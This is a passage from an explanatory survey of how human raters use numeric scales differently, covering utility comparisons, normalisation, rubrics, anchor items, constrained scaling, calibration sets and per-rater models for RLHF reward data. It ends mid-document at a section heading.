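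## Whether two raters' numbers mean the same thing

The offset and slope model treats every difference in spread as a difference in how raters use numbers. But raters may differ in how much they care. Suppose Dana and Eli rate the same robot clips and put them in the same order, but Dana's ratings run from 0 to 100 and Eli's from 40 to 60. Dana may use a wider scale, or the gap between a good clip and a bad one may matter more to her. If a developer averages their ratings, Dana's opinion counts five times as much as Eli's. That is a mistake if she only uses a wider scale, but arguably right if she cares five times as much.

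### Why ratings can't separate scale from strength of feeling

Suppose judged quality, $s$, has the same unit for everyone, so that it varies more for a rater who cares more. For any positive number $k$,

$$a_i + b_i s = a_i + \frac{b_i}{k}\,(k s)$$

Multiplying judged quality by $k$ and dividing the slope by $k$ leaves every rating unchanged, so collecting more ratings can't show which description of the rater is right.

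Eli's offset is 40. If his judged quality runs from 0 to 1, his slope is 20 to Dana's 100, and he cares as much as Dana does. If it runs only from 0 to 0.2, his slope is 100, the same as Dana's, and he cares a fifth as much.

Repeating items has the same limit. If Eli's ratings of the same clips are closer together a month later, his scale may have narrowed or he may have lost interest in the robot. Extending the scale doesn't help either. If Dana adds a 120 for a superb clip, we learn that she thinks it is better than the rest, but we can't tell how much better in a unit that Eli shares.

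### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) quotes the economist W. S. Jevons, who thought one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another without anyone being able to discover it.

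List considers increasingly rich kinds of evidence. Choices between options reveal only the order of a person's preferences, while choices between gambles also reveal how far apart the options are. If Eli is indifferent between a middling clip for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst, the middling clip's utility for him is halfway between theirs. But his choice doesn't reveal how the distance from worst to best compares with Dana's. Facial expressions, heart rate or how readily someone chooses might help, but only if the same sign means the same utility in everyone. Without that assumption, one could multiply Eli's utility by 10, divide by 10 the rate at which he shows it, and predict exactly the same behaviour.

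List concludes that evidence alone doesn't settle such comparisons, but that people can still make them by adding an assumption. They can assume that certain states, such as severe deprivation and complete satisfaction, are equally bad or good for everyone, or that the same observable signs express the same utility in everyone. The economist John Harsanyi defended the second assumption by arguing that it is unwarranted to suppose a hidden difference between people who behave alike. His argument doesn't resolve the case of Dana and Eli, because their ratings differ, and it gives no reason to attribute that difference to their scales rather than their feelings.

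Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that comparisons of utility between people can be wrong without being meaningless. He also separates comparing levels of utility from comparing differences. Finding the outcome with the highest total utility requires comparing only people's gains and losses, so their zero points don't matter. Similarly, if all raters judge the same items, differences in raters' offsets don't change the order of the average ratings, but differences in their slopes can. A developer who wanted the answer that leaves the least satisfied person best off would have to compare levels, so offsets would matter too.

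To defend comparing utility between people, Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses a unit from the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. For raters, the counterpart would be the smallest difference in quality they can reliably notice. A Bradley-Terry model that treats all raters as equally consistent makes a similar assumption, because it measures rewards by how reliably people choose. But people can easily notice a difference that hardly matters to them.

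### Averaging ratings on a shared scale

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) argues that putting all raters on a 0-to-100 scale doesn't make their numbers comparable. Its example is one rater scoring texts from 0 to 10 and another scoring them from 90 to 100. This example is milder than it looks, because the two raters' scores have different offsets but the same spread. If both rate every text, they have equal influence on the order of the averages. Dana and Eli's ratings would cause more trouble.

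Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend a proof by Craig Boutilier about when different people's utilities can be averaged. Given some standard assumptions about rational preferences, they can be averaged if everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst and on the value of each. In machine translation, a developer might achieve this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. For stories or conversation, people may not agree on what the best possible text is.

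Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose asking raters for probabilities. In their experiment, 90 people read five stories by each of five writers (four versions of GPT-3 and a human) and estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. Averaging these estimates reproduced all five relationships the researchers expected from earlier work, such as larger models writing better stories than smaller ones. Ratings from 1 to 5 reproduced only two of them.

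A probability has the same endpoints for everyone, but it measures confidence, so someone who is sure that one writer is slightly better and someone who is sure that the writer is far better should both answer 100 per cent. The method also depends on people reporting their confidence without bias, although some may avoid extreme percentages just as Eli avoids extreme ratings. It compares writers as a whole, so it doesn't supply the scores for single texts that a reward model needs.

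### The argument for normalising

Many developers normalise instead, which means rescaling each rater's numbers to the same spread. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Differences in spread between raters come from how they use numbers.
2. How a rater uses numbers has no bearing on how good an item is.
3. A reward model should ignore anything that has no bearing on how good an item is.

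If all three are true, developers should remove the differences in spread.

Experiments in which people choose their own numbers partly support the claim that differences in spread come from how raters use numbers. In Kahneman and colleagues' study, people who largely agreed on how severely to punish a company still chose very different dollar amounts. But spread also depends on the items, since a rater who sees only middling answers has little reason to use the ends of the scale. It may also depend on how strongly raters feel. A patient rating advice about their own illness may use extreme numbers because the stakes are extreme for them. If raters' use of numbers explains only part of the difference in spread, developers should remove only that part, but they can't tell from the ratings how large it is.

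How a rater uses numbers can carry information about quality, even though it is irrelevant to quality almost by definition. If the ends of the scale are labelled, say, "useless" and "perfect", Eli's ratings of 40 to 60 may reflect a considered judgement that no clip came close to either. He may also stay near the middle because he has no strong preferences, in which case his use of numbers is evidence of how he feels.

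Normalising raters' scores removes the whole difference in spread between them, whatever caused it. The argument for normalising therefore works only if irrelevant influences always account for all of that difference. Its other premise, that a reward model should ignore such influences, is hard to dispute.

For example, Dana, Eli and two other raters judge answers P and Q. Dana's scale runs from 0 to 100, and the others' scales run from 40 to 60.

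| Rater | P | Q | P, rescaled | Q, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Each of the other three | 48 | 55 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Average of all four | 56 | 46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

P wins on the raw ratings, and Q wins after rescaling. Rescaling removes the most important information in the data if Q contains advice that would harm Dana and nobody else. But if Dana just tends to use large numbers, the raw average lets her overrule the other three raters and gives them a reason to exaggerate next time.

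Comparisons involve this choice too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that when people disagree, Bradley-Terry training approximates the Borda voting rule, which scores an answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Each comparison counts once, however strongly the rater feels, so Q wins here as well.

### Equal say

A developer can also defend normalising as fair without claiming that everyone cares equally. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical paper mostly about weighing rival moral theories, distinguishes three aims of normalising. The first is to express a belief about how people's utilities really compare. The second is to stop a "utility monster", a person with enormously strong preferences, from dominating everyone else, even if those preferences are real. The third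 is to help people reach an agreement when no true comparison exists. Only the first aim requires assuming that everyone cares equally.

The paper's guiding idea is that theories one finds equally credible should have equal influence. Two objections are that more is at stake according to some theories than others, and that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't. Raters are people, so the fairness argument is stronger for them, provided they are entitled to a say at all.

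Giving raters equal say doesn't determine which measure of spread to equalise. The zero-one rule equalises their ranges by setting each rater's worst item to 0 and best item to 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this is the only way to compare strengths of preference, and also that it is unfair. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments don't show it is the only way. The economist Amartya Sen had already pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical.

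The choice of method can greatly change how much influence each rater has. Suppose Dana rates five clips 0 and five 100, while Fay rates one 0, one 100 and eight 50. The zero-one rule gives both a gap of 1 between their best and worst clips. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation gives Dana a gap of 2 and Fay a gap of about 4.5. The paper tentatively favours dividing by the standard deviation, because the zero-one rule gives too much influence to raters who, like Dana, use only the extremes.

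Developers must also decide whether to normalise within each prompt or across all of a rater's prompts. Suppose Dana rates two answers to a medical prompt 0 and 100, then rates two answers to another prompt 50 and 52 because they differ only in spelling. Applying the zero-one rule within each prompt makes the spelling gap as large as the medical gap. Applying it across both prompts keeps the medical gap 50 times as large. The paper argues for normalising across situations for this reason, and because normalising within each one can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

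Raters can exploit any of these rules by lying. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, this is true of every normalisation that never picks an outcome when everyone prefers another and doesn't let one person decide everything. If the rule divides by the standard deviation, for example, a rater can boost a favourite clip by rating it 100 and the other nine 50. The favourite then scores 3 standard deviations above the rater's average, while the highest of ten evenly spaced ratings scores 1.6.

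### Measuring strength of preference in dollars

Strength of preference matters even when a model is trained for only one person. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves this with two language models and two prompts, where each model gives the better answer to a different prompt. Two people can agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their comparisons are identical, any training method that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both people, and one of them will get the model they like less.

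The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Under the model, the two improvements would look equally important.

Five labellers stated the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one, though no money changed hands. One labeller gave 6.34 for replacing a reply that was only an error code, while a different pair, both adequate answers, got 0.13. Some labels used a different unit, in which a reference improvement was worth 1, much like a modulus in magnitude estimation. The dataset has over 25,000 judgements, and the labellers reported that naming an amount took only about 6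 to 10 per cent longer than choosing an answer.

In 401 tests with pairs of models that differed on three prompts, training on the dollar amounts favoured a model that labellers liked at least as much as the alternative 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for training on comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum trained full language models on the real data, both methods favoured the preferred response about equally often. But when each case was weighted by its dollar value, training on the amounts scored 57 per cent and training on comparisons 53 per cent.

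These results show that the amounts contain information that comparisons lack, but not that a dollar means the same to each labeller. Someone with more money may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum correct for such differences by dividing each labeller's values by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which models it favours, but the theorem only covers a single constant for the whole function. Dividing Dana's values by one number and Eli's by another changes their influence relative to each other, so justifying it requires the first premise of the argument for normalising, or an appeal to fairness.

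Whitfill and Slocum also report that the combined values have a single peak after this correction, and they take this as a sign that differences between labellers cause no problems overall. This is weak evidence, because the correction gives every labeller the same spread whether or not they care equally.

The correction is easier to defend because the aim is to satisfy one set of preferences, the developer's, and the labellers are a means of measuring it. If all five labellers are estimating the same values and have seen similar prompts, a difference in the spread of their ratings is probably a difference in units.

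### Whose scale counts

Whether a rater's strength of feeling should count depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators may have: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about something, or holding authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne uses these roles mainly to assess how developers choose, instruct and check annotators and combine their judgements, but the roles also matter for rating scales.

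If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, only the designers' scale counts. Coyne cites OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In such a project, a developer should convert Dana's and Eli's numbers into the ones the designers would have given. If the designers consider a fault minor, Dana's 0 is an error even if it expresses real outrage.

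Annotators who provide evidence about facts are more like thermometers, which can use different units as long as someone knows how to convert them. A medication dose doesn't become more wrong because a rater feels strongly about it, so the developer should remove differences in spread between raters that come from how they use numbers, and give more weight to raters with relevant expertise.

When ratings are evidence about a community's preferences, strength of feeling may be part of what the developer wants to measure. Suppose a slur deeply offends the small group it targets and mildly amuses everyone else. If the targeted group uses the full scale and the others stay near the middle, normalising the ratings can hide this difference in strength of feeling. Raw ratings can also mislead, because the groups may use numbers differently. The developer needs a common unit, from shared anchor items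 or some other source.

If annotators have authority, their ratings are closer to votes. Coyne argues that this authority requires a random or representative group. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point but leaves the method of combining judgements to further moral argument. Giving raters an equal say fits this role well, but it needn't mean that every question counts equally for every rater. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying payments from a fixed budget. With equal budgets, Dana could spend heavily on the questions she cares about most and have less left for the others.

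Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds formal or excited, experts can assess a medication dose, and a representative group can decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. A single rating of overall quality mixes these judgements, so one rule for handling the spread of ratings can't suit them all. A company's public description of the process also has to match the rule it used. If it says that representative raters decided how its model should behave, but it rescaled their numbers to agree with its own designers' ratings, the designers made the decision and remain responsible for it.

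## Giving every rater the same scale

A developer who wants every rater's 7 to mean the same thing can define the numbers before rating begins. The definition can be as loose as telling raters only that the scale runs from 1 to 10, or as strict as having them practise with feedback until they reproduce a taught scale. Stricter definitions bring raters' numbers closer together, but they take longer to teach and leave less room for judgements the developer didn't foresee.

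### Endpoints and labels

Fixing the endpoints gives all raters the same lowest and highest number. Boring (2004), in *Cognition and Psychological Scaling*, compares raters with thermometers to explain why this isn't enough. A few known temperatures are enough to calibrate a thermometer because its liquid expands predictably between them. People are less predictable, so two people who hear a tone as equally loud may call it 5 and 7 on the same ten-point scale. Even with fixed endpoints, the ratings in between shift with the other items shown, as they did for the dot patterns.

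Labels give meaning to the numbers between a scale's endpoints, but people can interpret the same label differently. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked online workers how much information was missing from answers to questions about news articles. The options were "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all". In one case, five workers disagreed about whether an answer was missing minor or major information, even though some who chose different labels had noticed the same omission: the answer didn't mention that sherpas might not return.

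Labels are not evenly spaced either. When Wadhwa and colleagues later converted these labels to points out of 100, "missing minor" averaged 78.6 and "missing major" averaged 50.9, so the three steps from "complete" down to "missing all" were worth about 21, 28 and 51 points. Regression on labels numbered 1 to 4 would treat those steps as equal.

### Written rubrics

A rubric describes what an item must be like to get each score. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues wrote a short description of every step on several five-point scales. On the correctness scale, an answer that is missing a little information but isn't misleading gets a 4, and an answer with minor invented facts gets a 3. They also set fixed deductions for answering in the wrong language. An answer to a Chinese prompt loses 4 points for coherence if it is in Japanese, but only 2 if it is in English, which the user can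 probably read.

They also defined preference strength by the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. "Slightly better" means a difference of at most 1 point, "better" means 1 or 2, and "much better" means at least 2. This gives annotators a shared idea of "much better", but the ranges overlap, so an annotator can still call a 2-point difference either "better" or "much better".

Some developers also test whether raters can apply the rubric. Annotators for the original HelpSteer dataset had to pass a training course and trial assignments before joining. Agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.89, but the researchers had filtered the judgements much as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference, so the figure can't show how much the rubric or the recruitment of annotators helped.

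Raters have less to interpret when they can count something. One question in *LLM-Rubric* (2025) is how many of a user's questions the reference documents could answer, with options such as "less than half" and "half or more". Human judges saw these descriptions without numbers, so they never had to decide what a 3 meant. This approach suits completeness better than a quality like humour, where there is little to count.

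### An anchor item for every step

A developer can define a step on a scale with an example instead of a description. In *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect*, Raj Prabhu, Tsfasman and colleagues (2024) had eight psychology students rate the mood of groups in recorded video calls, one 15-second segment at a time. In a pilot, four of the students used a standard picture scale. Its extremes showed stronger emotions than people usually express in such calls, so the ratings varied little. The researchers switched to a scale from 1 to 9, and the four students discussed candidate clips until they had chosen one to represent each number. The other students then learned the scale from those clips.

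Agreement was still only moderate. On a measure that counts differences in the level and spread of students' ratings as disagreement, it was 0.41 for how energetic the groups were and 0.58 for how pleasant their mood was. Correlation, which ignores those differences, was 0.51 and 0.64. The two measures would be equal if all the students' ratings had the same level and spread. They are fairly close, so most of the remaining disagreement was probably about the calls themselves. All the students learned from the example clips, so the study can't show how much the clips helped.

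*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used three example items per level to rate how demanding test questions are. Five people agreed on the correct levels through repeated rounds of discussion, and the language model GPT-4o rated the same questions. Agreement between the group's levels and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect. The researchers say the examples helped both the model and human readers.

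Anchor examples can set a common scale only for raters who agree with how the examples are ranked. A rater who thinks the example for 5 is better than the example for 7 has to ignore either the examples or their own opinion.

### Teaching a scale with feedback

West, Ward and Khosla (2000), in *Constrained scaling*, went further and trained people until they could reproduce a scale. Participants heard a 1,000-hertz tone, estimated its loudness with a number, and then saw the correct number according to the formula

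$$R = 16.6\,P^{0.60}$$

where $P$ is the sound pressure. A tone of 100 decibels gets about 100, and every drop of 10 decibels halves the number, so 90 decibels gets 50 and 80 gets 25.

After training, participants used the same scale, without feedback, to rate something else, such as a much lower tone or the brightness of a light. If they called a light 25, it should have seemed as intense as the tone they had learned to call 25. Every other trial was still a 1,000-hertz tone with feedback, to keep their scales from drifting.

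The training greatly reduced differences in how widely people spread their numbers. In magnitude estimation, these differences appear in the exponent of each person's response function, so dividing by a modulus can't remove them. Boring reprints a survey by West and colleagues of 14 earlier studies without such training. The table compares the survey with West and colleagues' first experiment.

| Difference between people's exponents | Earlier studies, average | Constrained scaling |
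|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 33% | 8.6% |
| Highest exponent divided by lowest | 3.0 | 1.28 |

If two people have exponents of 0.3 and 0.9, a tenfold increase in sound pressure doubles the first person's numbers and multiplies the second's by 8. With exponents of 0.53 and 0.68, which have a ratio of 1.28, the same increase multiplies their numbers by 3.4 and 4.8 respectively.

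*Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling* (Ward, Baumann and colleagues, 2015) describes evidence that the training doesn't simply force everyone to give the same answers. Trained people, like untrained people, had larger exponents for very low tones than for 1,000-hertz ones. The ratio between the two exponents stayed at about 0.7 even when the researchers taught a different scale, with an exponent of 0.30. But people can't learn every scale. When West and colleagues taught an exponent of 0.90, participants reached only 0.75.

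Real differences between people can also remain after the training. In an earlier study, West and Ward asked trained participants to rate how happy they would be to win between $50 and $1 million. Their exponents ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 for the tones, but from 0.06 to 0.39 for money. Doubling happiness would take about 100,000 times as much money for the person with the lowest exponent and about six times as much for the person with the highest.

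Such a result partly answers whether Dana cares more than Eli or only uses larger numbers, but it assumes that the training tones sound equally loud to everyone. Ward and colleagues accept that when this assumption fails, as it does for people with hearing loss, differences in the other ratings are meaningless.

The method also gave similar results in different laboratories. In nine experiments across four laboratories, the highest average exponent for the training tone was only 1.1 times the lowest in the first run after training. In 39 earlier experiments without such training, the highest average was 3.1 times the lowest. For tones that trained participants judged without feedback, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.4. That comparison excludes runs in which a person's numbers followed the loudness poorly, which were 19 per cent of the runs without feedback in the half-hour version of the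 procedure and 7 per cent in the one-hour version.

Even with feedback, the average exponent for the training tone fell from 0.56 to 0.49 over the session, which Ward and colleagues attribute to fatigue or boredom. Boring found that the range of items shown still affected ratings when people moved from one sense to another.

Judging a language model's answer is harder to teach because no formula gives the correct rating. Suppose a trainee gives a practice answer a 5 and the developer's key has a 7. The trainee may think less of the answer than the developer does, or may agree about its quality but use lower numbers. The feedback pushes the trainee towards 7 in both cases, so it teaches the developer's opinion along with the scale.

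A developer could avoid this by training raters on tones and then asking them to rate answers on the learned scale, so that the training contains no opinion about answers. Boring used a similar method for the visual appeal of web pages and reports that constrained scaling picked up differences better than magnitude estimation did. It is much less certain that people can apply a loudness scale to accuracy or kindness.

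### Calibration sets

Licht and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, report that evaluators still varied a great deal in how they used the scale after instruction and training. The researchers therefore gave every evaluator the same calibration set of items to score in addition to their own work. Because the evaluators worked on different languages, the set contained pairs of English sentences, one from a machine and one from a human translator, covering the whole range of scores.

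If the agreed average for the set is 3.0 and an evaluator's average is 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from each of that evaluator's scores. This corrects an offset but not a difference in slope. An evaluator who scores bad translations 1 point too high and good ones 1 point too low may still average 3.0, in which case the correction changes nothing.

In *SeamlessM4T* (2023), Meta's researchers mixed 500 calibration items into the evaluation of a translation system. They corrected each language's average score according to how its whole team of annotators had scored those items, so differences between annotators on the same team remained. They recommend including calibration items as a check on annotation quality, even if there are only 50 to 100.

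The smaller set is good enough for finding problems but less so for correcting scores. If an evaluator's scores typically differ from the agreed ones by 0.8 points in either direction, the average difference has a standard error of 0.04 points with 500 items and 0.11 with 50. Fifty items are enough to identify an evaluator who is one point too lenient, but they are only weak grounds for deducting 0.2 points from an evaluator's scores.

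Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied how annotators varied in evaluations for an annual translation conference. They discuss using calibration sets to screen annotators before they start work. Screening keeps out careless annotators, but also careful ones whose scores differ from the agreed ones.

A shared calibration set might have explained why the two vendors' annotators differed in HelpSteer3-Preference. If both groups had also judged the same hundred pairs in English, a difference on those pairs would have suggested that the cause was the annotators rather than the prompts.

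Developers can sometimes do without a common scale. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the same three annotators scored every system's translation of a given document, so any strictness would have applied to all the systems. This arrangement would also suit a reward model that compares answers to one prompt, but scores for different prompts might still come from different scales.

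### Rescaling from explanations

A developer can also apply a common rubric after collecting the ratings. Wadhwa and colleagues tried this with 12,600 judgements, each with a written explanation. They gave GPT-4 the worker's label and explanation, the article and a rubric, and had it produce a score from 0 to 100. Under the rubric, missing minor details cost 5 to 30 points and a missing major part cost at least 40. Two workers who described the same omission but chose different labels could then get similar scores. Developers can revise the rubric without collecting new ratings, provided the explanations contain enough detail.

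To test the method, three experts scored 145 of the judgements with the same rubric. The table gives the average distance from the experts' average score.

| How the label became a score | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 8.1 |
| The average GPT-4 score for each label, with the rubric | 8.4 |

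The rubric was clearly important. The individual explanations added less, since replacing each label with its average score was only 0.3 points worse. Within "missing minor", GPT-4 ordered the judgements somewhat as the experts had, but within "missing major" the experts largely disagreed with one another.

Rescaling barely changed agreement between workers, which was 0.32 with it and 0.33 without it. Agreement had little chance to change, because the researchers rescaled only judgements with one of the two middle labels, which made up 15 per cent of the data. The other 85 per cent stayed at 0 or 100. The result is therefore only weak evidence that workers disagreed about the answers and not just about the labels.

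Newer work often leaves out this step and has a language model apply the rubric directly. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, uses a separate rubric for each question. Its researchers refined their instructions to the scoring model until its scores stopped getting closer to human scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scoring model, the correlation between the two sets of scores reached 0.85. A high correlation doesn't prove that the model and the human raters use the scale in the same way, since subtracting 20 points from every model score would leave the correlation unchanged. The researcher who wrote the rubric also gave the human scores, which a second researcher checked, so the result concerns how well the model applies that researcher's standard.

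### When answers reach the top of the scale

A fixed scale can stop distinguishing good answers from better ones as models improve. In Wadhwa's data, workers called 33 per cent of an early GPT-3 model's answers "complete", but 77 per cent of a later version's and 81 per cent of GPT-4's. Most answers from the two newer models had the same label, and rescaling couldn't separate them because every "complete" answer scored 100.

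*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) found the same problem with a 100-point rubric for Korean essays. On one part of the rubric, every rating of a model's essay was the maximum. The criterion for suiting style to the type of text listed only 0 and 5, and 70 of 72 ratings of the models' essays were 5. The criterion for natural phrasing also listed only 0 and 5, but readers disagreed about whether the models or the students did better on it. A 100-point total can therefore hide how few distinctions some parts of a rubric allow.

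If raters give a 5 to every answer above a certain quality, a reward model trained by regression on their ratings learns to predict about 5 for all of those answers, and a system trained on the model's scores gains nothing by exceeding that quality. This may be fine for factual correctness, because an answer can't be more than completely correct, but a story or an explanation can nearly always be better.

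The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Borg designed the CR10 scale, which people use to rate sensations such as physical effort and pain, with verbal anchors but no fixed top. On this scale, 0 is "nothing at all", 3 is "moderate", 5 is "strong" and 10 is "extremely strong". Borg spaced the words unevenly so that the numbers would be roughly proportional to the strength of the sensation, with a 10 about twice as strong as a 5. The 10 stands for the strongest sensation of that kind a person has had so far, but someone who feels a stronger one can answer 11, 12 or more.

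A developer could adapt this by letting 10 stand for the best answers in a shared anchor set and allowing higher numbers for better answers. Raters could then extend the scale, much as Kharyal and colleagues' participants could, but would all share the same reference points up to 10. If they still gave the anchor answers the same numbers after extending the scale, the extension probably did not change the rest of it.

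Above 10, however, raters choose their own numbers again, so one person's 12 may be another's 15 until the developer adds an anchor item in that range. The 10 on Borg's original scale also depends on personal experience, so it may mean something different to a marathon runner than to someone who never exercises. Ward and colleagues suggest combining a later version of Borg's scale, the CR-100, with constrained scaling, but did not test the combination.

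### When agreement hides raters' own standards

When raters using the same rubric agree closely, they may share a standard or may have set their own aside. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two experts compared human and machine interpreters working between English and Chinese. They first used sample performances to agree on what the rubric's descriptions meant and how serious each kind of error was. They then rated five performances separately, and their agreement was 0.97 for meaning and 0.93 for language quality. With only five performances, the figure for language quality is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.99.

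The experts scored everything else together and settled disagreements by discussion, so the final scores don't show where they would have differed or which of them usually gave way. One of the two was the study's principal investigator, so that person's standard could have had more influence.

Researchers can also exclude raters who use an unusual standard. In *A Holistic Cascade System, benchmark, and Human Evaluation Protocol* (2023), annotators studied example ratings before judging how closely a translated recording matched the expression of the original. One annotator gave every system much the same ratings. The researchers took this as a sign of insufficient calibration and discarded that annotator's work. Their explanation is plausible, but the annotator may have heard no important difference between the systems.

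This loss matters most when raters represent the public, because a rubric can then replace the opinions the developer wanted to collect. Asking for an overall rating before raters see the rubric would preserve some of those opinions. A large gap between that rating and the rubric-based one might reveal a quality that raters care about but the rubric leaves out.

### What a fixed scale costs and what it removes

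Training a large group of raters takes a lot of time. Half an hour of practice for each of the more than 6,400 annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference would take over 3,200 hours. Continuing feedback takes even longer. Boring found that constrained scaling worked best with one training trial for every test trial, and at that ratio half of all judgements would add nothing new to the reward model's data. A short calibration set takes much less time, but it corrects less.

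A fixed scale also discards distinctions that raters could have made, as with the equally rated HelpSteer2 responses. More steps would preserve more of these distinctions, but each step would need its own description or example.

The table shows how far a fixed scale with good anchor items can correct the distortions described in earlier sections. Some entries are inferences, since no single study tested them all.

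| Distortion | Effect of a fixed scale |
|---|---|
| Different endpoints | Removes it |
| Different offsets and slopes | Labels help a little, anchor items and feedback probably more |
| Uneven steps | Makes them more alike between raters, but not necessarily equal in size |
| Influence of the other items shown | Remains, though keeping anchor items in view may weaken it |
| Influence of the first items | Anchor items across the whole range should reduce it |
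| Scale drift | Repeated feedback slows it and repeated anchor items reveal it |
| Criteria drift | A rubric slows it, but may itself become outdated |
| Changes of meaning after an extension | Prevents them by ruling out extensions, at the cost of a ceiling |
| Confusion of scale with strength of feeling | Remains, unless all raters experience the anchor items alike |

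## Learning each rater's scale from the data

A developer can also let raters keep their own scales and estimate each rater's response function from the ratings. Raters then need no training, and they can still make finer distinctions or extend their scales. But the developer often has only a few dozen ratings per rater, and more flexible response functions take more ratings to estimate.

The developer can use the estimates in two ways. One is to correct the ratings and train the reward model on the corrected ones. The other is to add a small component to the reward model, with separate settings for each rater. The reward model predicts an item's quality, and the component converts that prediction into the number a given rater would assign. Training adjusts both parts to match the actual ratings, and the developer discards the rater component afterward.

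### Standardising and straight lines

The simplest correction subtracts a rater's average from each of their ratings and divides the result by their standard deviation. It doesn't require raters to share any items, but it assumes that the items each rater saw were equally good and equally varied. Random assignment makes this roughly true only for raters with many ratings. With five ratings, a rater's average typically differs from their long-run average by 0.45 standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation is off by about a third.

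Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, program chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah give small samples as one reason such corrections fail. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, write that standardising confuses differences in scale with real differences in what people are reporting.

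A developer can instead estimate an offset and a slope for each rater, using items that several raters have judged. Suppose rater A gives two shared items a 1 and a 3, and rater B gives them a 3 and a 7. If both response functions are straight lines, B's number is always 1 plus twice A's, so B's 9 for another item corresponds to A's 4. The developer needs at least two shared items of different quality, and many more if the ratings are noisy. The raters needn't all judge the same items. If B also shares items with C, the developer can compare A with C through B.

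A straight line may be a reasonable approximation of how one rater's scale relates to another's. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one group's average answers to shared questions against another's, the points lay close to a line. Each person's response function could still be curved. If A writes $4s^2$ and B writes $9s^2$, B's number is always 2.25 times A's. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) looked at the shape directly and found that most survey respondents use scales linearly or deviate only mildly. But raters who see different sets of items can have response functions that curve in different ways, as range-frequency theory predicts, and then no offset and slope will convert one rater's answers into the other's.

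### A threshold for every step

Ordinal regression drops the assumption of even steps. It places a rater's thresholds along the range of quality, and the rating depends on which thresholds the item exceeds. In a common version, rater $i$ gives an item of quality $s$ a rating above $k$ with probability

$$P(y > k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,t_{i,k} - s}}$$

where $t_{i,k}$ is that rater's threshold between $k$ and the next number. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1. A rater whose threshold for a 5 is 3 gives it a 5 with a probability of 12 per cent, and one whose threshold is 1.5 does so with a probability of 38 per cent. A 5 from the first rater is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is excellent.

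In *OrdRec*, Koren and Sill (2011) used this idea to recommend products. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2023) describe the method as learning thresholds for each user that divide a bell-shaped curve into one region per rating. In *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, Koren and Sill say the method allows users to have different internal scoring scales and can extend most recommendation methods designed for numerical ratings.

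Separate thresholds for each rater suit self-made scales because raters can differ in how many classes they use and how they space them, but the model must then estimate more unknowns. A rater with ten classes has nine thresholds, and only items near a threshold help to locate it. If a rater has used the top number only once, the threshold for that number could be almost anywhere above the rater's other items.

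*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2026) studies in theory how many ratings a ranking takes when raters' scales are unknown. In the simplest case, everyone agrees about quality and makes no errors, but each person can only call an item good or bad, using a private threshold. If everyone had the same threshold, any number of raters could sort the items into only two groups. Different thresholds make a finer ranking possible, but ranking takes more ratings when the thresholds are unknown. If 100 items and the raters' thresholds are evenly spread, only about one rater in a hundred has a threshold between a given pair of neighbouring items. According to the paper, the minimum number of raters falls by a factor of $k-1$ with $k$ classes, so five classes require a quarter as many raters as two.

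### Rasch models and hate speech

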